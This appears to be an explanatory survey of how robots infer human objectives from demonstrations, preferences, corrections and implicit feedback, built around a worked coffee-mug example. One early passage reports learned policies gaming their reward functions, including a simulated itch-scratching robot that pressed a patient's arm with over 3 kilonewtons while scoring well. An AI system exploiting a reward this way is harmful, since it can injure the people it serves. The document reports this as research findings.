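# How robots learn what people want from demonstrations, corrections, preferences and implicit feedback, and what each method assumes about people

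## How human feedback becomes evidence about a reward

Reward learning is the part of robotics and machine learning that works out what a person wants from how they behave. The behaviour may be a demonstration, in which the person performs the whole task, or a physical correction, in which they push or pull a moving robot to change its path. It may be the answer to a preference query, in which the person sees two motions and says which is better. It may also be implicit feedback, which is behaviour that people carry out for their own reasons but that still gives information about what they like, such as walking around a carpet. To learn from any of these, a robot needs a model of human behaviour that connects them with an objective. Most methods use versions of one model, which treats each piece of feedback as the person's more or less reliable choice among several options.

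### Why robots infer objectives

The direct alternative is for an engineer to program a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's behaviour, and for a planning or learning algorithm to search for behaviour that scores well. People are poor at writing such rules. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers self-driving research that used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Researchers behind eight publications described how they had arrived at their reward functions. In every case, they had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the system learned to drive acceptably.

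A rule tuned this way fits the situations the engineer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target by dirt paths where possible. Her test sites have no lava, so she never thinks of it. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it. The paper proposes treating even a written reward function as evidence of which behaviour the designer liked in the places she was thinking of, which leaves open what she would want elsewhere.

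Language models now write many of these reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study, reports that the ones they write and revise typically far outperform human-written ones by the usual measure. But high scores can hide bad behaviour. One simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well under the benchmark's own rule, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Among 67 learned behaviours for simulated humanoids, nine earned over three quarters of the reference score, and raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both study authors, but the force measurement does not depend on their judgment.

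A fuller description does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model extremely detailed descriptions of the intended reward for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. The reward functions it wrote were often no closer to the intended reward than those it wrote with no description. Learning the weights from preferences between pairs of outcomes came much closer. Those preferences came from a simulated judge or a language model, so the experiment did not test how well people would do as judges.

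Engineers also lack some of the information they would need to set the right values at the factory. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) note in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that objectives differ from user to user and can change from task to task and even from day to day.

The argument for inferring people's objectives, rather than copying their actions, is that objectives carry over to new situations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the reward function the most succinct and transferable representation of a task, since a robot that has it can compute new behaviour when its surroundings change. Losey and colleagues give the example of a person pushing a robot's arm closer to a table. A robot that learned a reward function will also pass closer to the next table.

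### Four paths for a mug

In Losey and colleagues' running example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. If we add an open laptop to the table and allow the arm only four paths, we can do the inference by hand.

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task; here each path is one trajectory. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory that may matter to the person. In the mug example, the two features are how high the mug travels above the table and how much the path exposes the laptop to a spill. The reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The robot can measure the features itself, so it only has to learn the list of weights, θ. Weighted sums are an old convention that researchers still find convenient. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use one because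 it lets them pick informative questions efficiently, and they test it against true objectives that may not be weighted sums.

| Path | Height cost | Laptop exposure | Reward if only height matters | Reward if only the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: high, over the laptop | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Q: low, over the laptop | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| R: high, around the laptop | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| S: low, around the laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

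The robot planned P without knowing either preference. It considers two hypotheses about the person. Either only height matters, and the reward is minus the height cost, or only the laptop matters, and the reward is minus the exposure. Each starts with probability 1/2. This starting belief is the prior, and the belief after feedback is the posterior.

### From one answer to a belief

Suppose the robot shows the person Q and R and asks which is better, and the person picks Q. The answer fits someone who cares about height, and it would be a mistake for someone who cares about the laptop. How far it should move the robot's belief depends on how often people make that kind of mistake. The usual assumption is that they are Boltzmann-rational: they choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), so better options are likelier but mistakes happen. For an option c from a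 set of options C, with r(c; θ) for its reward under the weights θ,

P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, including c itself.

The rationality coefficient β represents how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option, whatever its reward, so feedback carries no information. As β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option, so each choice rules out any reward that ranks a rejected option above the chosen one. At β = 1, one extra unit of reward makes an option about 2.7 times as likely to be picked, and two extra units about 7.4 times. The value 1 has no special psychological meaning, because the effect of β depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

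Bayes' rule turns this model of the person around. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(c | θ′) × P(θ′),

with the sum now running over the hypotheses θ′.

For the mug, take β = 1. If only height matters, Q has reward 0 and R has reward −2, so the person picks Q with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881. If only the laptop matters the rewards swap places, and the probability of picking Q is 0.119. With equal priors the posterior for "height matters" is

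0.881 × 0.5 / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.881.

One answer has raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.881. The posterior equals the choice probability here only because the two hypotheses mirror each other and start out equally likely. With β = 0.5 the same answer would have raised it to 0.731, with β = 2 to 0.982, and with a perfectly reliable person to 1. A second, independent answer of the same kind at β = 1 would also raise it to 0.982, since each answer multiplies the odds by 7.4. The robot would have learned nothing from a question about P and S, because both kinds of person prefer S by the same margin.

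The robot keeps a probability for each hypothesis because behaviour seldom singles out one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this Bayesian approach, using an exponential model of the expert and a parameter for confidence in that expert. They built a small example in which at least three different reward functions explain the same actions. The mug example is also ambiguous, because a person who chooses S from all four paths might care about either thing.

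They also proved that a robot with such a belief can minimise its expected performance loss by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its probability, and acting optimally for the average. Performance loss is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. After the answer above, S is still the best path under both hypotheses. If something blocks S, the averaged rewards are −0.24 for Q and −1.76 for R, so the robot should take Q. Its expected performance loss is then 0.24, which is the 11.9% chance that the person cared about the laptop times the two units of reward the robot would lose in that case.

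In real problems, the sum in the Boltzmann formula may run over every path an arm could take, and the weights may take any value, so most methods approximate. Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used a grid of 1,371 candidate weightings for just three features for a robot arm: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the person.

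Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, and that nothing else is known about their errors. The maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least further information, is then the Boltzmann distribution. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β, and β is negative for a person who does worse than random choice. The derivation is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about a person's errors, but it doesn't show that those errors lack further structure. The formula also causes problems when several options are nearly alike, because the odds it gives between two options don't depend on what else is available.

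### One form for many kinds of feedback

A shove is less obviously a choice than an answer to "Q or R?", and a reward function cannot score a shove because it scores trajectories. Jeon and colleagues address both problems with a formalism that has two parts. The choice set contains the options the robot assumes the person chose from, and the grounding is the rule that maps each piece of feedback to a trajectory, or a distribution over trajectories, that the reward function can score. The robot assumes the person chooses near-rationally from the set, with the Boltzmann formula applied to the grounded trajectories. Bayesian updating then works as before.

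| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding | Does the person see the options laid out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | The trajectory performed | No |
| Physical correction | Every displacement the person could have given the robot at that moment | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the displaced point | No |
| Comparison (preference query) | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory picked | Yes |
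| Implicit signal, such as the state in which someone left a room | Every state the room could have been in | The past actions that could have led to that state | No |

The groundings for demonstrations and comparisons are trivial. For a correction, the robot looks for the trajectory closest to its own plan that keeps the same start and end and passes through the point to which the person pushed it. It measures closeness so that neighbouring points move together. If someone presses the arm down halfway through P, the robot assumes they want a path that dips gradually and rises again, but they may have intended more or less than that.

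Jeon and colleagues retell an earlier example of how the state of a room can be evidence of what people want. A robot arrives in a home where it could reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. People must have been walking around the carpet, so the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone do so.

The options a person did not choose are also evidence about what they want. A robot that stands still forever obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted it to stand still could have said so, which suggests that they want something else. The formalism captures this reasoning by treating the instruction as a choice from a set of possible instructions. Alice's reward function is likewise a choice from the reward functions she might have written, and its grounding is the behaviour it produces in her test sites. Switching a robot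 off is a choice between the halted motion and the rest of the plan. Even a person's decision to push the robot when they could have spoken can count as a choice.

Jeon and colleagues did not expect the form to fit every type of feedback, but researchers still use it. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues drew on it in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) to study six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and descriptions of features. They simulated the feedback, and their baseline assumed a perfectly reliable person. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same choice sets, groundings and β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. With exactly two options, the Boltzmann formula is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which is also the standard assumption for training language models on human preferences.

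### Options that nobody showed

In a comparison, the person sees the choice set on a screen. For the other types of feedback in the table, the robot has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving the choice set unstated, because a person giving a demonstration can choose from far more options than anyone could display. They also called it risky, because the robot may guess wrong.

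The error comes from the sum in the Boltzmann formula, which compares the chosen option with every option the robot assumes was available. An option that was never available therefore counts as one the person turned down. Suppose a person cares only about keeping the mug low but, from where they sit, can guide the arm only along the two high paths, P and R. Both are equally bad to them, and they choose R by chance. A robot that knew the real options would lower its probability for "height matters" from 0.5 to 0.362. A robot that assumes all four paths were open lowers it to 0.119, because it reads R as a rejection of Q and S, and so becomes 88% sure that the person cares about the laptop.

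Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied mistakes of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In one of their examples, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts concludes that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

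They then measured the harm in simulation, on four grids with patches of lava and a goal square. A simulated person always gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set, with 24 trials for each type of mismatch. The median performance loss, relative to a robot that knew the true choice set, was zero for every type, so most of the errors did not change what the robot went on to do. In one type, the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one, and the mean loss was 0.228. In another, it contained the better option but lacked some of the person's, and the mean loss was 2.059, with one trial reaching 24.7.

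The large losses arise because the robot's set can omit the worse options that the person really had, which can leave the demonstration as the worst option in the set. If a person wanted a short route with little lava but had only bad routes to choose from, the robot can then learn the opposite, that the person prefers long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large assumed choice set, so that it includes the person's real alternatives. However, a few extreme trials drive the average behind that advice, and the experiments used randomly drawn choice sets on toy grids, with no human participants. Assuming too large a set can also cause errors. In both the peanuts and the high mug path examples, the robot's set contained everything the person could do and more, and the robot drew a badly wrong conclusion. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes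 that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had considered others as well, and the loss was 0.666.

When a robot shows people their options, it doesn't have to guess what they were choosing from, but it learns less from their choice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 conceptual framework, describes how a choice from a larger set can rule out more alternatives, but people's answers may also vary more.

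### What to ask of any method

The mug calculation assumed answers to four questions that any method that learns from people has to answer somehow: what the person could have done, how reliably they choose, what they believe, and what they care about that the robot cannot represent.

Designers can overlook options even in well-studied settings. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), earlier methods for learning from corrections assume that people give feedback by moving the robot. But someone who sees the mug heading over a laptop may well move the laptop instead of the arm. If the choice set contains only pushes, the robot records no objection to P. The paper adds changes to the scene as a second way to correct the robot.

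A single β cannot fully describe how reliable a person's feedback is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann model as standard and notes that a fixed β treats every departure from the person's reward as uniform random noise. Random errors average out over many answers, but if a bias is consistent, more data only makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. The right β may also differ between a push and an answer on a screen. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), where the robot predicts people's movements, offers a second interpretation of β as confidence in the model of the human, so a low β may not reflect anything about the person.

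People also act on beliefs that may be false. Someone who thinks the mug is empty will choose Q over R, and the robot will conclude that the laptop does not matter to them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid but make different choices because they hold different beliefs about the environment. Its model of choice takes beliefs into account and recovers the same reward function from both. A model that assumed both people's beliefs were correct would have had to attribute their different choices to different goals.

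The last question, whether any of the robot's hypotheses is true, is the hardest for the robot to raise by itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household scene in which a person keeps guiding a robot arm so that cups stay close to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list, so the probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis is false. Suppose the person with the mug picked Q because the high path passes in front of their face. The robot has no feature for that, so it still assigns a probability of 0.881 to "height matters", and each further answer of the same kind brings it closer to certainty.

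## Learning from demonstrations

A person can demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arm by hand, steering it by remote control, or doing the task themselves while the robot watches. The robot can learn from the recording in two ways. Direct imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) to do what the person did. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain what the person did, and the robot then uses that function to plan its own behaviour.

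### Copying actions and explaining them

Suppose someone guides the mug to the table ten times. Nine of the paths are low, and one is high because their arm was tired. A policy that imitates the recordings perfectly will carry the mug high about one time in ten. Inverse reinforcement learning can treat the high path as a mistake because its model of the person allows for mistakes. A robot that plans with the resulting reward will carry the mug low every time, and it can look for another low path if someone puts a vase in the way.

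Inverse reinforcement learning requires more assumptions about the person than imitation learning, which assumes only that the recorded actions are worth repeating. The robot has to assume which options the person had, how reliably they chose good ones, and whether they were simply doing the task or trying to teach it.

Poor demonstrations harm both methods. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) write that people give poor demonstrations because demonstrating takes concentration, some motions are physically hard to perform, and the training scenes may never test an important feature. They cite two responses from 2025. Sakr and colleagues define measures of demonstration quality that emphasize consistency, while Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate each demonstrator's expertise so that the robot doesn't have to weight them all equally.

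### Finding a reward that fits

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found that many reward functions would make it so. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that favours the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives.

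Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can perform about as well as an expert without ever finding the expert's reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies that produce the same average features earn the same reward, whatever the weights are, so the robot only needs to match the expert's averages. But many mixtures of behaviour can have the same averages, and matching alone doesn't determine which one the robot should choose.

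Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated averages, their method takes the one that adds no further preference. This gives the probability of a demonstration ξ as

P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(ξ′)),

where φ(ξ) lists the features of the trajectory, θ · φ(ξ) is their weighted sum, and the sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have performed. It is the Boltzmann formula with β absorbed into the weights. For several independent demonstrations, the robot multiplies their probabilities and looks for the weights that make the product as large as possible. At those weights, the average features under the model equal the average features in the demonstrations.

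For example, nine of the ten mug demonstrations were low and one was high. Suppose that five crossed the laptop and five went around it. The model then has to make low paths nine times as likely as high ones. High and low paths differ by two units of height cost, so each unit must lower the reward by ln(9)/2, or about 1.10. The laptop gets a weight of zero, because the person crossed it as often as someone who did not care about it would.

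The sum in the denominator has too many terms to write out for a road map or a robot arm. Ziebart and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of every path that can follow each state. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which the method uses to adjust the weights.

The researchers tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips not used for training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% when the prediction was simply the fastest route. To save computing time, the researchers considered only a smaller set of reasonably good routes instead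 of every possible one. This shortcut also assumes that the drivers were choosing only among those routes.

The maximum entropy method returns one set of reward weights, whereas the Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir published a year earlier returns a posterior distribution over reward functions. The Bayesian method also scores a demonstration action by action, and makes each action's probability grow exponentially with the best total reward the expert could still obtain after taking it. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of this method that picks the single most probable reward function under a prior favouring rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is not exploring and follows the same policy throughout, which rules out a teacher who varies each demonstration to show something new.

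By 2022, maximum causal entropy had become the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). It handles tasks in which chance affects the outcome of an action, so the person has to act before knowing what will happen.

None of these methods removes the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect knowledge of someone's optimal behaviour does not identify their reward function. But they prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify it under a model of noisy choice. In the mug example, repeatedly watching someone take S, the low path around the laptop, does not help. If something blocks S, the path they choose instead will help to show which feature they care about.

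Another difficulty is the robot's model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship between what people want and what they do is very complex. Most of the remaining evidence on demonstrations concerns where the standard model gets that relationship wrong.

### Options the person did not have

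Suppose the person demonstrates Q, the low path over the laptop, with β = 1 and equal priors as before. If the robot assumes that all four paths were open, the probability of Q for someone who cares only about height is

1 / (exp(−2) + 1 + exp(−2) + 1) = 0.440.

For someone who cares only about the laptop, the probability is exp(−2) divided by the same sum, or 0.060. The posterior probability of "height matters" is therefore 0.881.

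Now suppose the person was using a joystick that raises and lowers the arm but cannot steer it sideways, so they could perform only P or Q. Someone who cares about height would still pick Q with probability 0.881, but someone who cares about the laptop would pick it half the time, because both paths cross the laptop. The correct posterior probability that the person cares about height is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.5) = 0.638. A robot that assumes all four paths were available is overconfident, because it mistakes the joystick's limit for a decision not to go around the laptop.

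Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by whether the person could perform the best option in either set and by how the robot's assumed set overlaps with the real one. The last two columns of the table show their simulation results.

| Class | Could the person perform the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Usual effect on the robot's belief | Mean performance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
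| A1 | Yes | Only some of the person's options | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All of the person's options and more | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of the person's options and some others | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All of the person's options and more | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of the person's options and some others | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a set that contains only options the person had cannot include a better one that they lacked. Losses are measured against a robot that knows the true choice set, so they can be negative when a wrong assumption happens to move the belief closer to the truth. The effects on belief are only tendencies. For example, if the person with the joystick does care about height, the mistake belongs to class A2, yet the robot was overconfident.

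The opposite values for A1 and A2 follow from a theorem. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the loss, so the expected loss is zero when both versions of the mistake are equally likely. Real mistakes need not balance this way, because an engineer who regularly overlooks the limits of a joystick will make the same kind of mistake each time.

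Their test with routes that had to end at the goal shows how the meaning of a word can lead to a mistake. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where the trip ends, which left them with a long route through lava. The robot assumed that they had also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, so it wrongly treated their choice as a rejection of that route. Its resulting belief was less confident than it should have been, so overconfidence did not cause the loss of 0.666.

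In class B3, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. For example, a person wants the mug low, but books on the table leave only two possible heights, 30 and 40 centimetres. They choose 30. The robot does not know about the books and assumes the options were 0, 10 and 30. It considers two hypotheses, that each 10 centimetres of height lowers the person's reward by one unit or that it raises it by one. Because 30 is the highest option the robot considers, it becomes 96% sure that the person wants the mug high. If it had known the true options, it would have been 73% sure that they want it low.

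Adding the missing 40-centimetre path to the robot's list lowers its confidence in the wrong answer from 96% to 88%. Freedman and colleagues recommend this change when they advise designers to assume a large choice set. Here it makes the mistake smaller, but to correct it the robot would have to find out about the books.

### Paths that look alike

Even a correct list of options can mislead the robot if many of the options are nearly the same. Suppose the list contains ten almost identical versions of Q and one version each of P, R and S. When the person demonstrates one of the versions of Q, the posterior for "height matters" is 0.696, compared with 0.881 when the list has a single Q. With ten versions of R and one of Q, it is 0.960. The person does the same thing in each case, but the posterior changes because the Boltzmann formula gives every path its own term in the sum, so a group of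 similar paths takes up more of the probability.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction, which they named LESS. It divides the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(r(ξ; θ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is highest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases smoothly as their features become more different. Ten identical versions of Q together then get the weight of a single path, so the posterior returns to 0.881. A bandwidth parameter sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar, and it is computed from the spread of the sampled trajectories.

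To see whether people behave this way, Bobu and colleagues asked 80 people online to choose a route around an obstacle in a small grid, then excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group, of 37 people, saw two more right-hand routes with the same length and number of turns. If each new route were as attractive as the original right-hand one, the Boltzmann formula would predict that the share choosing left falls to 47.5 / (47.5 + 3 × 52.5), or 23%. LESS treats the three right-hand routes as one, so it predicts that the share stays at 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% of the second group chose left.

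The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, a test with 37 people can easily miss a moderate error, and the share who chose left was below the LESS prediction. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted. The experiment is good evidence that people do not treat similar routes as fully separate options, but it tested only a single choice on a toy map with the routes already drawn.

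Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm that was carrying a coffee mug. In separate tasks, they had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. The arm has too many possible paths to list, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. For the laptop task, LESS gave the robot more consistent beliefs from one sample to another than the Boltzmann formula did when the samples had 10, 30 or 100 paths, but not when they had 300 or 1,000. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann formula gave more consistent beliefs than LESS. The experiment had no true reward function to compare these beliefs with, so it could not show which model's were more accurate.

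Ziebart and colleagues give an earlier example of this disagreement, with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that chooses one action at a time, like Ramachandran and Amir's, gives the separate route a 50% probability and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities change for the return journey. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, which Ziebart and colleagues considered an advantage. LESS moves the separate route back towards 50% if the other two have similar features. Unlike the action-by-action model, it groups routes by their features, so its probabilities don't depend on where the routes fork.

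### Wanting a different drive from one's own

All these methods assume that people demonstrate the behaviour they want from the robot. For a car, this means aggressive drivers want an aggressive car and cautious drivers want a cautious one. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator.

Participants first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session they rode as passengers through parts of it in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

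On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. They also tended to prefer the style they thought was theirs, with a correlation of 0.86 between the defensiveness of the two. But the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they had actually driven, and on each task between 46% and 67% of them failed to identify their own driving.

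The gap between the style participants chose and their own driving was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task they chose, on average, a more aggressive style than their own. The main test also counted several choices by each person as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence from 15 people. The simulator gave no sense of motion, so participants may have misjudged speed. A later simulator experiment, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), similarly found that some participants wanted a car that drove as they did, but most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

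Someone who brakes late because they enjoy being in control may dislike late braking as a passenger. Inverse reinforcement learning could perfectly recover the reward behind their driving and still produce a ride they don't want, so this problem is different from noise in the demonstrations. Basu and colleagues concluded that a car would need other kinds of input from its users to learn how they want to be driven.

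The controls can also change what a person demonstrates. In pilot tests, the simulator's steering was too sensitive and its brakes were not sensitive enough. This made the driving jerky, and some participants recognised their own driving by the jerks. One remembered having to stop at an intersection after pressing the brake too early. Basu and colleagues adjusted the controls and smoothed the recordings before the second session. A learning method that used the raw recordings could have inferred that people preferred to drive jerkily.

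### Doing the task and teaching it

People sometimes change their behaviour because they know someone is learning from it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if they simply do the task well, and pedagogic if they choose the demonstration that best reveals their objective. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on both equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

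The robot then sees someone stay on the pavement. If it started with equal priors and assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to 2/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability rises to 1, because a teacher who was allowed on the grass would have used it. The pedagogic assumption lets the robot learn faster if the person was teaching, but if they were only walking home, the robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden even though they never meant to tell it that.

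Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. By definition, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching can do no better. A person who teaches also does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The proof holds for any task in which the robot and the person share a payoff, as long as trying to teach does not lower that payoff when the robot is literal.

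They then used data from 60 online participants who had moved through grids with tiles of three colours, each either safe or dangerous. Participants earned two cents a point. Those in the teaching group were told that another person would learn from their demonstration, and they received that person's points as a bonus. As the theorem predicts, a robot that assumed people were teaching when they were not did significantly worse than a robot that took teachers' demonstrations literally. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that took demonstrations literally did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, although the difference was not significant.

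Part of the explanation is that people do not all teach in the same way. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the teaching group, while the literal model better described about 90% of the literal group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. The real participants must also have departed from the model in some other way.

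Milli and Dragan fitted a mixture of the two models that predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also constructed a case with nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does but gives the true objectives a lower joint probability (0.125 against 0.148). To infer an objective, a robot needs to know how behaviour differs between people with different objectives, and a model can predict well overall while getting those differences wrong. So LESS's better prediction of which way people go around an obstacle doesn't prove that a robot using it will learn their objectives more accurately.

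### Asking for what the demonstrations left out

Milli and Dragan suggested that designers might do better to help people teach than to build robots that assume people are teaching. Merker and colleagues tried a version of this. They started from a gap in the maximum-entropy calculation for the ten mug demonstrations. The calculation gave the laptop a weight of zero because half the paths crossed it, but that pattern could come from someone who did not care about the laptop or from someone who was concentrating on keeping the mug low.

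They make the ambiguity explicit by giving each feature i its own rationality coefficient:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(ξ)).

βᵢ represents how carefully the person attended to that feature. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour, so an indifferent person (θᵢ = 0) and a distracted one (βᵢ = 0) give identical demonstrations. The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which features remain, for instance that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

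Twelve people tested the request on a real robot arm carrying a mug. They knew from the start that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot just asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was unsure about. The robot then learned a reward function from the new demonstrations and a fixed initial set.

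On a scale normalised by the range of true rewards, the reward rose by 0.021 after an explanation but fell by 0.018 after unguided demonstrations and by 0.016 after a rollout. The differences between explanation and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but they came at least partly from how the robot weighted the features. In the explanation condition alone, the robot had information about which feature the person had been asked to attend to, so it gave that feature a high βᵢ in the new demonstrations and the other features a low one. Without that weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 even after an explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

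The explanation changed how people gave demonstrations. Most participants reported concentrating on the feature that the robot had named, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features, which suggests that they paid less attention to those. After watching a rollout, they often misidentified the feature that the robot had failed to learn. But the robot's explanation was always correct in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the missing feature. The detection step ran only in simulation, where it generally led to better rewards than asking about features at random.

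Telling participants what to concentrate on did not make the work feel significantly easier. Five participants preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two the unguided request. One who preferred the rollout said it was easier to teach the robot by making the smallest possible change to a path it already had.

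## Learning from physical corrections

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying their coffee mug too high can push the arm down while it moves, instead of giving a new demonstration. Robots that work near people usually respond to a push with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way under the person's hand and returns to the plan when they let go. Impedance control treats the push as a disturbance, so a person who wants the mug low has to hold the arm down all the way to the table.

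*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argued that the push is also information about the robot's reward function. The robot had planned the best path it could find for that function, so if someone makes the effort to push it off the path, the function is probably wrong. The robot should correct the function and replan the rest of the motion. Earlier methods also learned from corrected paths, but they only improved the robot's next attempt.

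### From a push to new weights

The derivation starts with a robot that knows its own state x, meaning the positions and velocities of its joints, but not the person's weights θ. At each moment the robot applies torques u_R and the person applies torques u_H. The reward at that moment is

r = θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²,

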